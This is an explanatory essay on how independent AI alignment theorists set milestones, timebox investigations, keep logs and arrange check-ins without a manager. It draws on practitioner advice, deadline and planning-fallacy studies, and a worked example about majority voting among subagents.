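# Self-set milestones, research logs and check-ins for solo alignment theorists

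## What a theorist without a manager has to do alone

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many researchers study it by training models and running experiments, while theorists work with definitions, arguments, toy models and proofs. Some theorists have no employer or supervisor. They live on a grant or savings, pick their own questions, and have to notice for themselves when a question is no longer worth the time. To manage this, they use a few tools, such as dated milestones, fixed time limits, daily logs and scheduled reports to another person. Most of these tools come from other kinds of work.

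### The work and the state of the field

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that researchers call "alignment": getting a system to do reliably what its users ask, keeping deployed systems from worsening harmful social trends, and keeping very capable future systems from pursuing their own goals against human interests. These aims can conflict. For example, reducing a model's hallucinations serves the first aim, but someone with the third may worry that it also makes a deceptive system more competent. The theorists discussed here mostly have the third aim.

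Much of their work is called agent foundations, which tries to define mathematically what an agent is and how agents behave. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the job as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair plans no experiments because the powerful agents in question do not exist yet and current models, in Altair's view, do not show the behaviour that needs explaining. One commenter objected that humans and current models are both available for testing, and that if a theory of agency applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it on anything stronger. Another replied that relativity and the Turing machine both grew out of this sort of thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. They disagree about whether a theorist can tell a useful formalism from a merely elegant one without data. Whoever is right,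 a theorist working in Altair's way can go for weeks without a result from outside their own thinking.

Practitioners often call the field preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page on the wiki that Altair writes for an agent foundations project, defines it as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Researchers roughly agree on which phenomena need explaining. But the problems have no well-defined success criteria, according to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, and part of the task is to find definitions that other people will come to accept. This is awkward for a solo theorist, who cannot settle alone whether a definition has succeeded. Researchers were still arguing over the basics in 2026, when *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed rules for what should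 count as evidence in the field.

Not everyone in the field agrees that it is confused about agency. In *We are confused about agency*, a researcher points out that economics, statistics, decision theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and thinks it about 65% likely that "confused" is the wrong description. A commenter replied that the existing framework, in which an agent chooses whatever has the best expected outcome according to its own preferences, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one can be found. The researcher disagreed, but granted that the concepts needed for alignment itself are missing. So even on the more optimistic view, a theorist cannot look up what a finished answer would look like.

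### Why people do it alone

John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, takes "independent" to mean self-employed, so the researcher has to work out what to do, what to prioritize and how to be useful, with no standard agenda to follow. Wentworth counts this as an advantage, because if nobody has the right framing of the problem, the field needs people who aren't committed to the current ones. The drawback is that the researcher has to do a lot of explaining. Wentworth compares the situation to optics before Newton, when, in Kuhn's account, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and argued with rival schools as much as they studied nature.

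In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) describes an apparent paradox in working independently. Institutions would like to hire anyone who can construct a good agenda, and anyone who can't yet do so is unlikely to do good work unsupervised. Hobbhahn answers that plenty of people are exceptions. Some have an agenda that no existing group pursues. Others can't move city, want to work part-time, or are between jobs in a field with too few posts.

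Funding for solo theorists has always been uneven. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018 and waited about a year for the first grant, but reported an income of about $90,000 in 2021 from grant applications that each took a day to write. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* (2023) describes a newcomer who failed to get a follow-on grant and signed up to deliver food while waiting for other replies. Larger sums are available now. *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million and typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. OpenAI named theoretical work among the things it hoped outside teams would do. But Dan Braun complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) that jobs and funding still favour unambitious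 problems. A solo theorist therefore has limited time before the money runs out, and is often under some pressure to choose a question that looks safe.

### What a manager supplies

MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, shows what a solo theorist lacks because it splits the supervisor's job between two people. By default, the mentor meets the researcher for 30 minutes a week and discusses only what happened in the research and what to do next. A research manager handles the rest, including accountability, as one of them explains in *What I like about MATS and research management*. *About my Job*, by a manager who worked in the London office in 2025, lists weekly goals, project planning, preparation for programme deadlines, and feedback on whether a direction is tractable as parts of the job. This manager also made a point of pushing back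 on plans, having found that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a researcher into unfruitful work.

Five of these functions matter most here, and each has a rough substitute.

| A manager supplies | The solo theorist substitutes |
|---|---|
| Targets | A milestone: a result or product, named in advance, by which to judge progress on a set date |
| A deadline | A timebox: a fixed amount of time for one question, after which the theorist must stop and decide what to do next |
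| A regular question about progress | A check-in: a scheduled report to another person or to a language model on what the theorist planned and did. A research log, a dated record of what the theorist tried, expected, found and left open, gives the check-in something to go on |
| An outside judgement of the work | A check-in with someone who knows the field, and a direction review: a scheduled examination of whether the research direction is still worth pursuing |
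| Permission or pressure to stop | A kill criterion: a condition, usually with a date, written down in advance, that ends a line of inquiry if it comes true |

A research direction is the broad question a theorist works on for months or years. A line of inquiry is one approach to that question, and may last only days. The distinction matters most in the last two rows, because a theorist can drop an approach and keep the question.

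Some of a manager's jobs are easier to replace than others. Setting a date and asking whether someone kept to it take no expertise. The London manager found that deep technical understanding of a project was often unnecessary, because a general conversation about priorities and doubts was already useful. A friend outside the field could do all of this, but the solo theorist still needs a competent reader to judge whether a definition is any good.

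Daniel Filan of MATS reports that researchers there estimate they get 18% more work done, on average, with a research manager. Each manager has about six researchers, so that adds up to roughly one extra researcher's output. Filan calls the figure plausible but not obvious. It is the researchers' own guess, with no comparison group, and they all had mentors as well, so it doesn't show what someone with neither a manager nor a mentor would gain. More supervision is not always better, and people working alone can impose too much of it on themselves. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager who made the team unhappy by asking for written outcomes every morning, a report every evening and slides for each weekly meeting.

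### Hobbhahn's default path

In 2022, Hobbhahn also sketched how an independent grant tends to go when the researcher does nothing special to change its course. The sketch is a guess based on conversations with many people about independent research. The steps below roughly follow it, each with the device that might have changed things.

1. Someone excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal. A person with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible, and the grant comes through. A plausible proposal need not name anything that will exist by the second month, so the first milestone belongs here. So does an early check-in: Hobbhahn suggests showing a two- or three-page plan to someone more senior before starting.
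2. The researcher makes some progress and then hits unexpected roadblocks. A timebox would set a day for deciding whether to push on. A log would preserve what the researcher had expected to happen, which is easy to misremember later.
3. The roadblocks turn out to be worse than they first looked. This is the moment for a kill criterion, provided the researcher wrote it before getting attached to the approach.
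4. The researcher shrinks the project, finds it still too ambitious, and carves out a small subquestion. A direction review would ask whether the subquestion matters for the reason that the original one did.
5. The grant is nearly over, so the researcher writes up the unfinished work and publishes it. An earlier milestone for the write-up, and someone asking about it every week or two, would have brought this problem forward while there was still time to act.
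6. Readers are kind about it. The researcher feels dissatisfied and moves on to other things. Shelving, which means stopping while recording what would justify a return, would at least leave the next attempt a better starting point.

Hobbhahn attributes the pattern to the fact that most things that improve independent research take active effort, and people do not know these options exist or do not think they are open to them. In an ordinary job, a supervisor might tell you to cut your losses, but a solo researcher has to make that decision alone. Hobbhahn prefers to commit from the start to publishing a product, even a negative one.

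The sketch covers AI safety research in general, and theory probably makes the third step harder to recognise. An experimenter's roadblock is often a run that visibly fails. A theorist's is a proof they can't find, which might mean that the claim is false, the definitions are wrong, or the proof needs another week. The fourth step is also hard to judge, because narrowing a question is normal good practice in mathematics. It becomes a problem when each cut only avoids the latest obstacle. Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that selection effects across the whole field favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things. A researcher cutting scope alone at the end of a grant faces much the same pull towards easy work.

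### Later accounts, and the kinds of evidence

Abram Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust project update*, describes a more recent case, that of an established theorist living on grants and donations. In 2025 Demski published two papers, held weekly meetings with four mentees, and wrote a post every day in November at a writing residency. A planned series of videos explaining the research agenda was delayed, and the first two went up only as Demski was writing the update. The work that got done mostly involved other people or a fixed schedule. This fits the case for check-ins and deadlines, though Demski gives the simpler explanation of disliking listening to recordings of oneself. Demski wrote the update mainly because the funding platform Manifund had prompted it.

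Stopping a project is harder to arrange. In *Research update* (2025), Ram Rachum told a mailing list about feeling for some time that it was necessary to move on from trying to get AI agents to form groups, but resisting because there was always more to try. Rachum was already sending the list regular updates, so reporting on a project evidently does not by itself give a researcher a reason to end it. Another researcher, on sabbatical, dropped several projects quickly and published what remained in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*. Both were doing empirical work, where failure tends to show sooner than in theory.

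Working alone is also a matter of degree. Gretta Duleba became independent at the start of 2026 and was waiting to hear about a grant, but she was studying Wentworth's research programme with his help (*Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, 2026). A few hours of explanation gave her enough to work on for about a week.

Most of the evidence about milestones, logs and check-ins comes from practitioners describing what they did and what they think helped. A few cases have a fuller record, such as Thomas Kwa's year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Psychologists have also run experiments on goals, deadlines and monitoring. These have proper comparisons, but their subjects were doing other tasks, often ones with a clear end point, so anyone applying the results to theory has to argue that they carry over.

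### An invented case

Suppose a hypothetical theorist has a six-month grant to study one question: when does a group of "subagents" act like a single agent? This matters for alignment because an AI system might contain many parts with different aims, and reasoning about "the system's goal" is only safe if the whole behaves as though it had one.

Each subagent ranks the options from best to worst without ties, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The group acts like one agent if its choices between pairs of options form a ranking of the same kind.

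The theorist's first idea is that the group of subagents decides by majority vote. The group prefers option A to option B if more than half of the subagents rank A above B, and an odd number of subagents rules out ties. The theorist wants to know when these pairwise preferences form a consistent ranking.

The case is simple so that a reader can check the mathematics with pencil and paper. Real problems in alignment theory are much messier. The funder expects a report at the end of the sixth month and has asked for nothing before then.

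## Setting milestones when results cannot be scheduled

Theorists can't promise to prove a theorem by a given date. "Prove the main result by month three" is a poor milestone because a theorist who misses it can't tell whether they worked badly or were trying to prove something false.

A usable milestone is something the theorist can deliver however the mathematics turns out. In practice, that means an artefact, a decision or a set number of attempts.

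### Artefacts, decisions and counts

An artefact is a piece of work that another person could look at, such as a definition, a worked example, a counterexample, or a post explaining why an approach failed. A worked example is a fairly safe promise because a theorist can nearly always finish one by the end of the week. A counterexample is riskier because it exists only if the claim is false, so the theorist should promise either a counterexample or a list of the cases checked.

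In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu wants examples to be very precise. He considers a set of animal pictures, some of them dogs, too vague. He prefers a set of 1,000-bit sequences drawn from a stated probability distribution, where a sequence counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1. These sequences are of no interest in themselves, but anyone can check how a proposed method treats them.

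A decision is the easiest milestone to promise because it doesn't require a discovery. For example, a theorist might promise that by the end of April they will either choose one of two rival definitions or write down why neither works. Decisions are also easy to make carelessly, so the milestone should specify what evidence the theorist will use, such as how each definition handles four listed examples.

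Counting attempts suits the period when a theorist doesn't yet know which result to aim for. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recommends a game called Builder/Breaker, in which one player proposes a design for a safe AI and the other looks for the reason it would fail. A solo theorist plays both parts. The advice is to break five proposals, do something else for a while, then write one or two proposals and break those along with more from the literature. Benson-Tilsen wants beginners to attack mostly complete proposals, because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", presumably meaning designs that keep moving the hard part out of sight.

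Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on the problem but wrote the advice in a single day, and says that it comes without evidence and isn't a consensus view, so there is nothing special about a target of five broken proposals a month. The target is useful only with a rule for what counts as broken. Benson-Tilsen wants the theorist to find the fundamental reason that an idea can't work, generalise it boldly into a claim of the form "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute that claim. Five proposals broken this way would be a respectable month's work, but proposals that the theorist merely found unconvincing wouldn't count.

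### Goals for months, weeks and days

Milestones also have to fit together, so that a page of examples due on Friday contributes to the work the grant funds. The sequence of posts that begins with Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) sorts aims into three tiers. A goal is the purpose of the whole project and usually takes months. A sub-goal is the purpose of the current part of the project and takes weeks. An objective is a concrete outcome for the next few days, up to about a week. The sequence also recommends writing a plan with a time estimate for each step, though the researcher is expected to depart from it a good deal.

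Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, wrote for people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, but hoped the advice would also help in other empirical sciences with short feedback loops, and possibly more widely. An interpretability researcher can often test an idea quickly, so an objective set on Monday may produce a result by Wednesday. Theorists can use the goal and the sub-goal with little change, but they need to choose the objective more carefully. A theorist whose objective for the week is "find the right definition" may have nothing to check the definition against. "Work out by hand three examples that the definition must handle" is a better objective because it supplies some of the missing feedback.

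According to Nanda, junior researchers often get stuck because they think they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. During exploration it is normal to have no clear goal, and progress can be judged by whether you are learning enough for the time spent. This gives a theorist a reason to count attempts in the first weeks and promise artefacts later, once there is a question for them to address.

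### Promising an answer, even a negative one

For the overall goal, the most useful commitment is probably Hobbhahn's promise to publish a product whatever happens. The product is a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is only a list of things the researcher tried that didn't work. Hobbhahn contrasts this with the view that there is no reason to plan outcomes because they are unpredictable. Theorists can control whether the post appears, even though they can't control whether the theorem is true. Hobbhahn also suggests setting intermediate goals, or criteria for judging afterwards whether the research succeeded.

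Reporting a negative result in theoretical research takes more work than it sounds, because failing to prove a claim doesn't show whether the claim is false. A useful negative post lists the approaches tried, shows the step where each one failed, and preferably gives the smallest example that makes it fail. These details are hard to reconstruct in the last week of a grant, so a theorist who means to publish either way has to record them from the start.

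Nanda sees a danger in aiming at publication too early. A researcher who thinks from the outset about getting a paper into a conference may choose questions that look good over ones that matter, or collect the kind of evidence that reviewers like. Hobbhahn's version avoids most of this because the researcher commits to a question and writes it up in a blog post, which has no reviewers. Funders do read blog posts, though, so some of the temptation remains. Nanda does want the writing to start early, typically a month before a conference deadline, because people often find that they didn't understand a project until they wrote it up. On a six-month grant, that would mean starting the write-up by the end of month five.

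### Tao's steps as a source of milestones

A theorist who knows the goal but not how to reach it can borrow intermediate milestones from the mathematician Terence Tao's account of how mathematicians usually solve a major problem. Xu quotes the account to correct the picture of someone sitting in a room and having a brilliant insight. It has more than twenty steps, which may take several mathematicians years or decades, and many of the steps would make a publishable paper. The table pairs some of the early steps with something a solo theorist could put a date on.

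| Tao's step | A milestone to match |
|---|---|
| Isolate a toy version of the problem and solve it by some method A | The toy problem in writing, with a solution or the point where A got stuck |
| Try A on the full problem; it fails, but it extends to a few more toy cases | A list of cases that A handles and cases that it doesn't |
| Realise that A relies on some property P, and conjecture that P always holds | A statement of P, marked at the line of the argument that uses it |
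| Discover counterexamples to the conjecture, and study the simplest | A search through the small cases, with whatever it turned up |
| Trace A's failures to P and give up on modifying A | A decision, on a set date, to keep A or drop it |
| Notice a resemblance to a problem in another field, and ask the experts there | A reading list and a question sent to a named person |

Tao's later steps include finding one conjecture that covers all the known cases and proving that it would settle the original problem. He calls this a major reduction, even though the conjecture itself is still unproved.

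Only the steps that involve trying something can be scheduled, because the others are things to discover or realise. The sequence is also a stylised story about problems that someone eventually solved, and it assumes a clear problem statement at the start, which an alignment theorist may not have yet. The first two rows of the table still work without one, but the later rows need at least a draft definition.

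### Units of progress, and Darwin's year and a half

Xu thinks a theorist should make steady progress. Over days and weeks, they should be able to point to concrete examples or algorithms that count as "units of progress" towards the final goal. A sense of understanding the problem better doesn't count unless it is based on something similarly concrete.

Xu's own problem, eliciting latent knowledge, shows how small a unit can be. The aim is to get an AI to report what it knows, even when its sensors would mislead a person. Suppose two cameras, x and y, watch a diamond. A camera shows a diamond if the diamond is really there (d) or if someone has hacked that camera (hx or hy):

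x = d OR hx
y = d OR hy

The report that people want is d. "x AND y" would be a bad substitute because it is also true when someone has stolen the diamond and hacked both cameras. If the two hacks always happen together, as a single event h, then x = d OR h and y = d OR h. Since d and h play the same role in both formulas, the formulas can't distinguish a real diamond from a hack. Either the problem is impossible or the toy model has left out something that real cases contain, so the theorist now has something definite to look for. This argument fits on half a page and could take an afternoon.

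A commenter on Xu's post objects that advice like this would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle*, where he spent five years exploring, basically for fun, and noticed the small differences between animals that led him to natural selection. Once Darwin was convinced that species change, he needed about another year and a half to work out why. Within a few months he saw that breeders change animals by selecting them, but he didn't see that nature could do the selecting until roughly a year later, after reading Malthus and having a flash of insight in a carriage. During that year he read, wrote, talked to breeders and kept his confusion in mind. The commenter wouldn't call this obvious, concrete progress, and so doubts that a lack of visible units of progress is strong evidence of being stuck. The commenter also cites Faraday, who ran many experiments because they seemed interesting.

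Xu had described the post as one way of doing one type of research. The commenter thought alignment theory most lacked work like Darwin's, and worried that readers would take the post as general advice for the field. Another reader asked whether "days or weeks" was the right timescale for computational complexity theory, or for other alignment research.

The two descriptions fit different work. Xu has a task, knows that the answer should be an algorithm, and has an easy way to reject a bad one, by finding a case where it does the wrong thing. Two weeks without a new example or counterexample is therefore a bad sign, and Xu starts to worry after only about three days on a single step. Darwin had observations and a question, but no list of candidate answers to test. Agent foundations contains both kinds of work. Checking whether a proposed definition of "agent" wrongly includes a thermostat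 is like Xu's work, while asking what a goal is is closer to Darwin's.

Neither side offers much evidence. The commenter picked Darwin because the story ended well, and histories rarely mention people who stayed confused for eighteen months and then gave up. The example shows that a long quiet spell can come before a great result, but not how often that happens. Xu's units don't guarantee a result either. Xu's group thought its early proposals had a real chance of working, and none of them did. The group learned something from each failure, and Xu was still working on the problem when the post appeared.

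Darwin couldn't have promised to find a mechanism by a set date, but he could have promised to question ten breeders, or to write a page on each suspected cause of change, including an observation that it fails to explain. After the insight about breeders, he could have written an account of how selection works on a farm, ending with the question of what does the breeder's job in the wild. In Tao's terms, the farm is the toy case, and its solution relies on somebody choosing, which the full problem seems to lack. That is much easier to see with hindsight. None of these milestones required him to know the answer, and none would have stopped him reading Malthus. They would have been little use during the *Beagle* years, when he wasn't yet trying to solve this problem.

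After a month with no new example, counterexample or algorithm, a theorist doing Darwin's kind of work can fall back on a slower test and check whether the written question is sharper than it was a month ago. A sharper question still counts as an artefact. Two months in a row without one should worry someone on a six-month grant more than it would have worried Darwin, who had family money.

### Whether deadlines help

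The best-known evidence for putting dates on milestones comes from a paper that has since been retracted. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reported that deadlines people set for themselves improve their work, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper in September 2026 after a failed replication and evidence of data tampering, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper had been cited more than 2,100 times, so a theorist is likely to keep encountering its conclusions.

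In the first of its two main studies, 99 professionals on a course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other chose their own, and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. Only 27% of them set all three deadlines for the last day, and the section with fixed deadlines reportedly earned higher grades, 88.76 against 85.67. In the second study, 60 people proofread three texts over three weeks and were paid 10 cents per error found, minus $1 for each day late. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly did best, followed by those who chose their own deadlines, then those with a single deadline at the end.

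Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson examined the proofreading data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026). The reported averages were 136.1 corrections for the group with weekly deadlines and 71.1 for the group with one final deadline, a gap they considered implausibly large. In the final-deadline group, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" with exactly the same number of corrections on every text. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had altered 13 final course grades, 12 of them in the direction that favored the hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update* (2026), a statement on his website, Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies but said he could not answer the questions about them from his records.

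In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) collected new data from 124 participants, using the same kind of proofreading task as the original study at double the pay. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. About nine in ten of the people who could set themselves binding deadlines did so anyway. Many participants never finished, and even the group with weekly deadlines handed in only 52% of its texts. An earlier round with 120 people had similar results. In that round, 51 people never submitted the first text, and 19 of them never logged in after the opening session (2024 draft of the replication). Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the original paper's very large effects, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

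Deadlines can also do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment in which Burger and colleagues offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% of those with only the final target succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In their own 2020 experiment, Hyndman and Bisin used tasks that people either completed or didn't, and accepted no late work. People did worse with deadlines, apparently because they left the work until the last moment and misjudged how hard it would be.

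That last setting looks most like theory. A proof is usually either finished or not, and its difficulty is hard to judge beforehand. Any deadline also removes the option of doing the task later under better conditions, perhaps after reading the paper that supplies the missing idea. A hard deadline for a proof therefore seems risky, while one for a list of cases is less so because half a list is still useful. This is only an analogy, since the participants were mostly doing dull tasks for small sums.

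There is still a modest case for dates. Hyndman and Bisin found that intermediate deadlines made people finish tasks earlier, though no better. For a theorist who has to choose between two approaches, learning that one of them fails is more useful in month two than in month five. Wertenbroch points out that demand for binding commitments has held up across many studies, including the replication, but wanting a deadline is not evidence that it works.

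### How long things take

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were near the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished within the study period predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate, and just under half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The thesis had no external deadline, so it resembles a solo theorist's project more closely than most tasks in this literature do.

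In a second study, students expected to finish their coursework in 5.9 days, well before the deadline at 12.9 days, but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline but only 39% met their prediction, so the deadline seems to have determined when they finished much more than their own plan did. A third study recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would get the work done, and only 3% were about what might go wrong. Later researchers have found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks, according to the literature review in *Backward planning*.

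Buehler and colleagues also tried to correct the error, using a one-hour computer assignment. Reminding students of their past record had no reliable effect. A third group got the reminder and also had to say when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and to describe how that might happen. In this group 60% finished by the time they predicted, against 29% of students who got no such instructions. Their predictions were still off by about as many days on average as everyone else's, but were as likely to be too long as too short. This exercise should make a theorist's milestones slip less often, but it won't show which ones will slip.

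Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Planning Fallacy*, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one or, better, asking an experienced outsider. This only works if similar projects exist, and there are hardly any for a theorem that nobody has proved. Reading a technical paper, working an example by hand and writing a post all have similar past cases. A theorist who records estimates in a daily log will soon have personal figures for all three, which is one more reason to base milestones on artefacts.

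### Easy milestones

People who set their own milestones can also choose ones they are sure to meet, and they may do so without being dishonest. A theorist who has missed two in a row will naturally make the third smaller, and may leave out the part that mattered. Milestones based on counts, such as the number of proposals broken, are especially easy to game because the literature contains plenty of weak proposals that anyone could break in a few hours.

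Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems are hard to explain, so they attract less funding and fewer collaborators, while neat mathematical problems are easier to win support for. He tells researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them recognition or money. A milestone chosen with the funder's report in mind can likewise favour work that wins support over work that matters, even if the theorist meets it honestly and on time.

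Theorists can partly guard against setting milestones that are too easy by asking what Xu asks before starting any calculation, "What do I hope to learn?" They can write the answer beside the milestone, and it should name at least two outcomes that would lead to different next steps. If the theorist already knows how the exercise will come out, or would do the same thing next week regardless, the milestone is probably too easy. A theorist determined to fool themselves can still do so, but anyone who later reads the plan will be able to see the choice they made.

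### The invented case: a first plan

The theorist studying majority votes among subagents now has to fill in the three tiers. The first draft of the goal is "prove that majority choice gives a consistent ranking". The theorist strikes it out, because the claim might be false. The replacement reads:

- **Goal, end of month six:** publish a post giving a condition on the subagents' rankings that guarantees a consistent majority ranking, or else listing the conditions tried, with an example that defeats each one.
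- **Sub-goal, end of week four:** decide whether to keep majority vote as the model of the group, based on the small cases and at least one candidate condition in writing.
- **Objective, Friday of week one:** work out every case with three subagents and three options, and mark whether the majority preferences form a ranking.

The condition "all the subagents have the same ranking" would meet the goal trivially, because the group would then have that ranking too. To rule this out, the theorist also requires that the condition allow at least two subagents to have exactly opposite rankings.

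The objective has a finite number of cases to check. Call the first subagent's favourite option A, its second choice B and its last C. Each of the other two subagents can rank the options in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 cases, with three pairs of options to check in each. The theorist had thought of starting with two options, which would have produced a theorem by Monday lunchtime, but already knew that a majority always produces a ranking when there is only one pair.

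The theorist writes down what the objective should settle next to the objective itself. If all 36 cases give a ranking, the next step is to look for a general proof. If some don't, the next step is to find out what those cases have in common. The theorist estimates that the work will take two days and allows five in the plan.

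## Timeboxed investigations

Unlike a milestone, a timebox can succeed without a deliverable, as long as the theorist stops when it ends and decides whether the question deserves more time.

### Running a timebox

The theorist begins by writing down the question, what an answer would look like, and what they hope to learn from it. Most first attempts at the question are too big. Miranda (2026), who teaches research methods at Stanford, gives the example of a project on whether ordinary people are responsible for internet trolling. A narrower question, closer to something a researcher could begin to answer in a week, is whether ordinary people wrote the flagged comments under politically charged articles on CNN.com. Likewise, "what is a goal?" is a research direction, while "does this definition still give the right verdict for an agent that can edit its own memory?" might take two days. The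 answer could be yes, no, or an example where the definition gives no verdict. Writing down those three outcomes beforehand makes it harder to count a vague sense of understanding as an answer.

The next step is to set a length, and practitioners suggest very different ones because they are timing different things. Nanda tells researchers who feel stuck to set a timer for five minutes and list things they could do. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, breaks work into tasks of roughly 20 minutes to two hours. Miranda wants a question that a one- or two-week sprint can settle, and suggests marking the result's due date on a calendar as though you had to present it to an adviser that day.

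Xu's time limit is the most specific to theory. Xu divides the work into four modes: deciding what should happen in realistic cases, working out what that means for simple cases, proposing an algorithm that handles the simple cases, and looking for cases where the algorithm goes wrong. Spending a day or two in one mode is common, but after about three days Xu would start to worry, because the feedback comes from moving between modes. The whole problem may still take months, but a theorist who has polished a definition since Monday should be testing it on examples by Thursday, even if the definition isn't ready.

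While the timebox runs, the theorist works on the question without revising the plan. Nanda treats choosing priorities and carrying them out as separate modes and advises against mixing them. Ideas for other questions can go on a list. The theorist should stop early only if they have the answer or discover that the question makes no sense as written.

When the time runs out, they stop, write down what happened and choose one of four options.

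Extending the timebox makes sense if the theorist can say what remains and roughly how long it will take. Xu quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos on John von Neumann, who would work through a huge computation while searching for a counterexample, when many others would have looked for an easier counterexample. Long but routine work of this kind is a good reason for an extension, but a feeling of being close is a poor one. The theorist will probably feel just as close when the extra time ends, so one extension should be the limit.

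Changing approach is right when the current one seems to be the obstacle. This is hard to judge after a single attempt, because a bad approach and a hard problem produce the same lack of results. If a second approach gets stuck at the same place, that suggests the problem is hard. Shelving suits a question that still matters but needs something the theorist doesn't have yet, such as a theorem from another field. Stopping for good is right when the theorist has answered the question or no longer needs to. In Steinhardt's view, ruling out an idea takes a solid argument that it can't work, so running out of time isn't enough.

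### Which question to take first

Steinhardt used to start projects with the easy parts, but he would often hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away most of his earlier work. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may be hard only in that it takes a long time. His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which favours steps that are quick and likely to fail.

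He measures this in two ways. One is the failure rate. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

−ln(p) / T

and the step with the highest rate goes first. The formula assumes that a fatal problem is equally likely to turn up in any hour of the work. The chance of getting through all T hours without meeting one is then e^(−rate × T). Setting that equal to p and solving for the rate gives the formula.

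The other measure is the expected time saved by doing a step first, which is its chance of failure multiplied by the time the other steps would take. The researcher can skip those steps if the first one fails. The table applies both measures to Steinhardt's two examples.

| Step | Time | Chance of success | Failure rate | Expected time saved if it goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, familiar calculation | 12 hours | 90% | 0.009 per hour | 10% × 2 hours = 0.2 hours |
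| Short, unfamiliar step | 2 hours | 65% | 0.215 per hour | 35% × 12 hours = 4.2 hours |
| Easy task | 30 minutes | 90% | 0.0035 per minute | 10% × 240 minutes = 24 minutes |
| Hard task | 4 hours | 40% | 0.0038 per minute | 60% × 30 minutes = 18 minutes |

In the first example, both methods put the short step first by a wide margin. That step would stay first unless its chance of success were above about 98%, so a bad guess at that probability does little harm.

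In the second example, the failure-rate method puts the hard task first and the time-saved method puts the easy one first. The time-saved method assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a task. The failure-rate method assumes it can show at any point, and a task with a 60% chance of failing will often fail early. The order hardly matters here, though. If failures show only at the end, the expected total time is 246 minutes with the easy task first and 252 with the hard one first. If they can show at any point, it is about 170 minutes with the easy task first and 169 with the hard one first.

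A search for a counterexample can end at any moment, so the failure rate suits it fairly well. But an attempt to prove a false claim may never visibly fail, because the theorist can always try one more variation. A timebox at least sets a point when the theorist must treat the lack of a proof as information.

Both methods assume that the project needs every step to succeed. But often a theorist is choosing between two ways to prove the same lemma, and then the rule is misleading. If either approach would do, it is better to start with the one that has the higher chance of success per hour.

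Steinhardt says that he made up the numbers in his examples and that he sorts real tasks into rough bands of probability. He made little progress for more than a year before working this way and completed about one project every four months afterwards, though he says other changes contributed. Because this is one person's experience in machine learning and mathematics, the arithmetic is a better reason to follow the rule than his track record.

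Miranda teaches a version without numbers, which the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein calls vectoring. The researcher finds the assumption that would sink the project if it were false, then tests it with as little work and money as possible. Miranda and two colleagues suspected that the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger language models came from how researchers measured them. The cause could have been the scoring method, small test sets or gaps between the sizes of model tested. Larger test sets meant writing new questions, and training one more large model would have cost at least a million dollars. Changing the scoring method took a small edit, so it was the best place to start. Miranda concludes that researchers should sometimes work on the biggest risk they can tackle this week, even if a bigger one exists.

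### Cheap tests before long proofs

Even after sorting the steps, the researcher finishes one before learning anything about the next. Steinhardt prefers to "de-risk" them all first, which means finding a low-effort way to become fairly confident that each step is feasible before carrying any of them out. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before building all of it.

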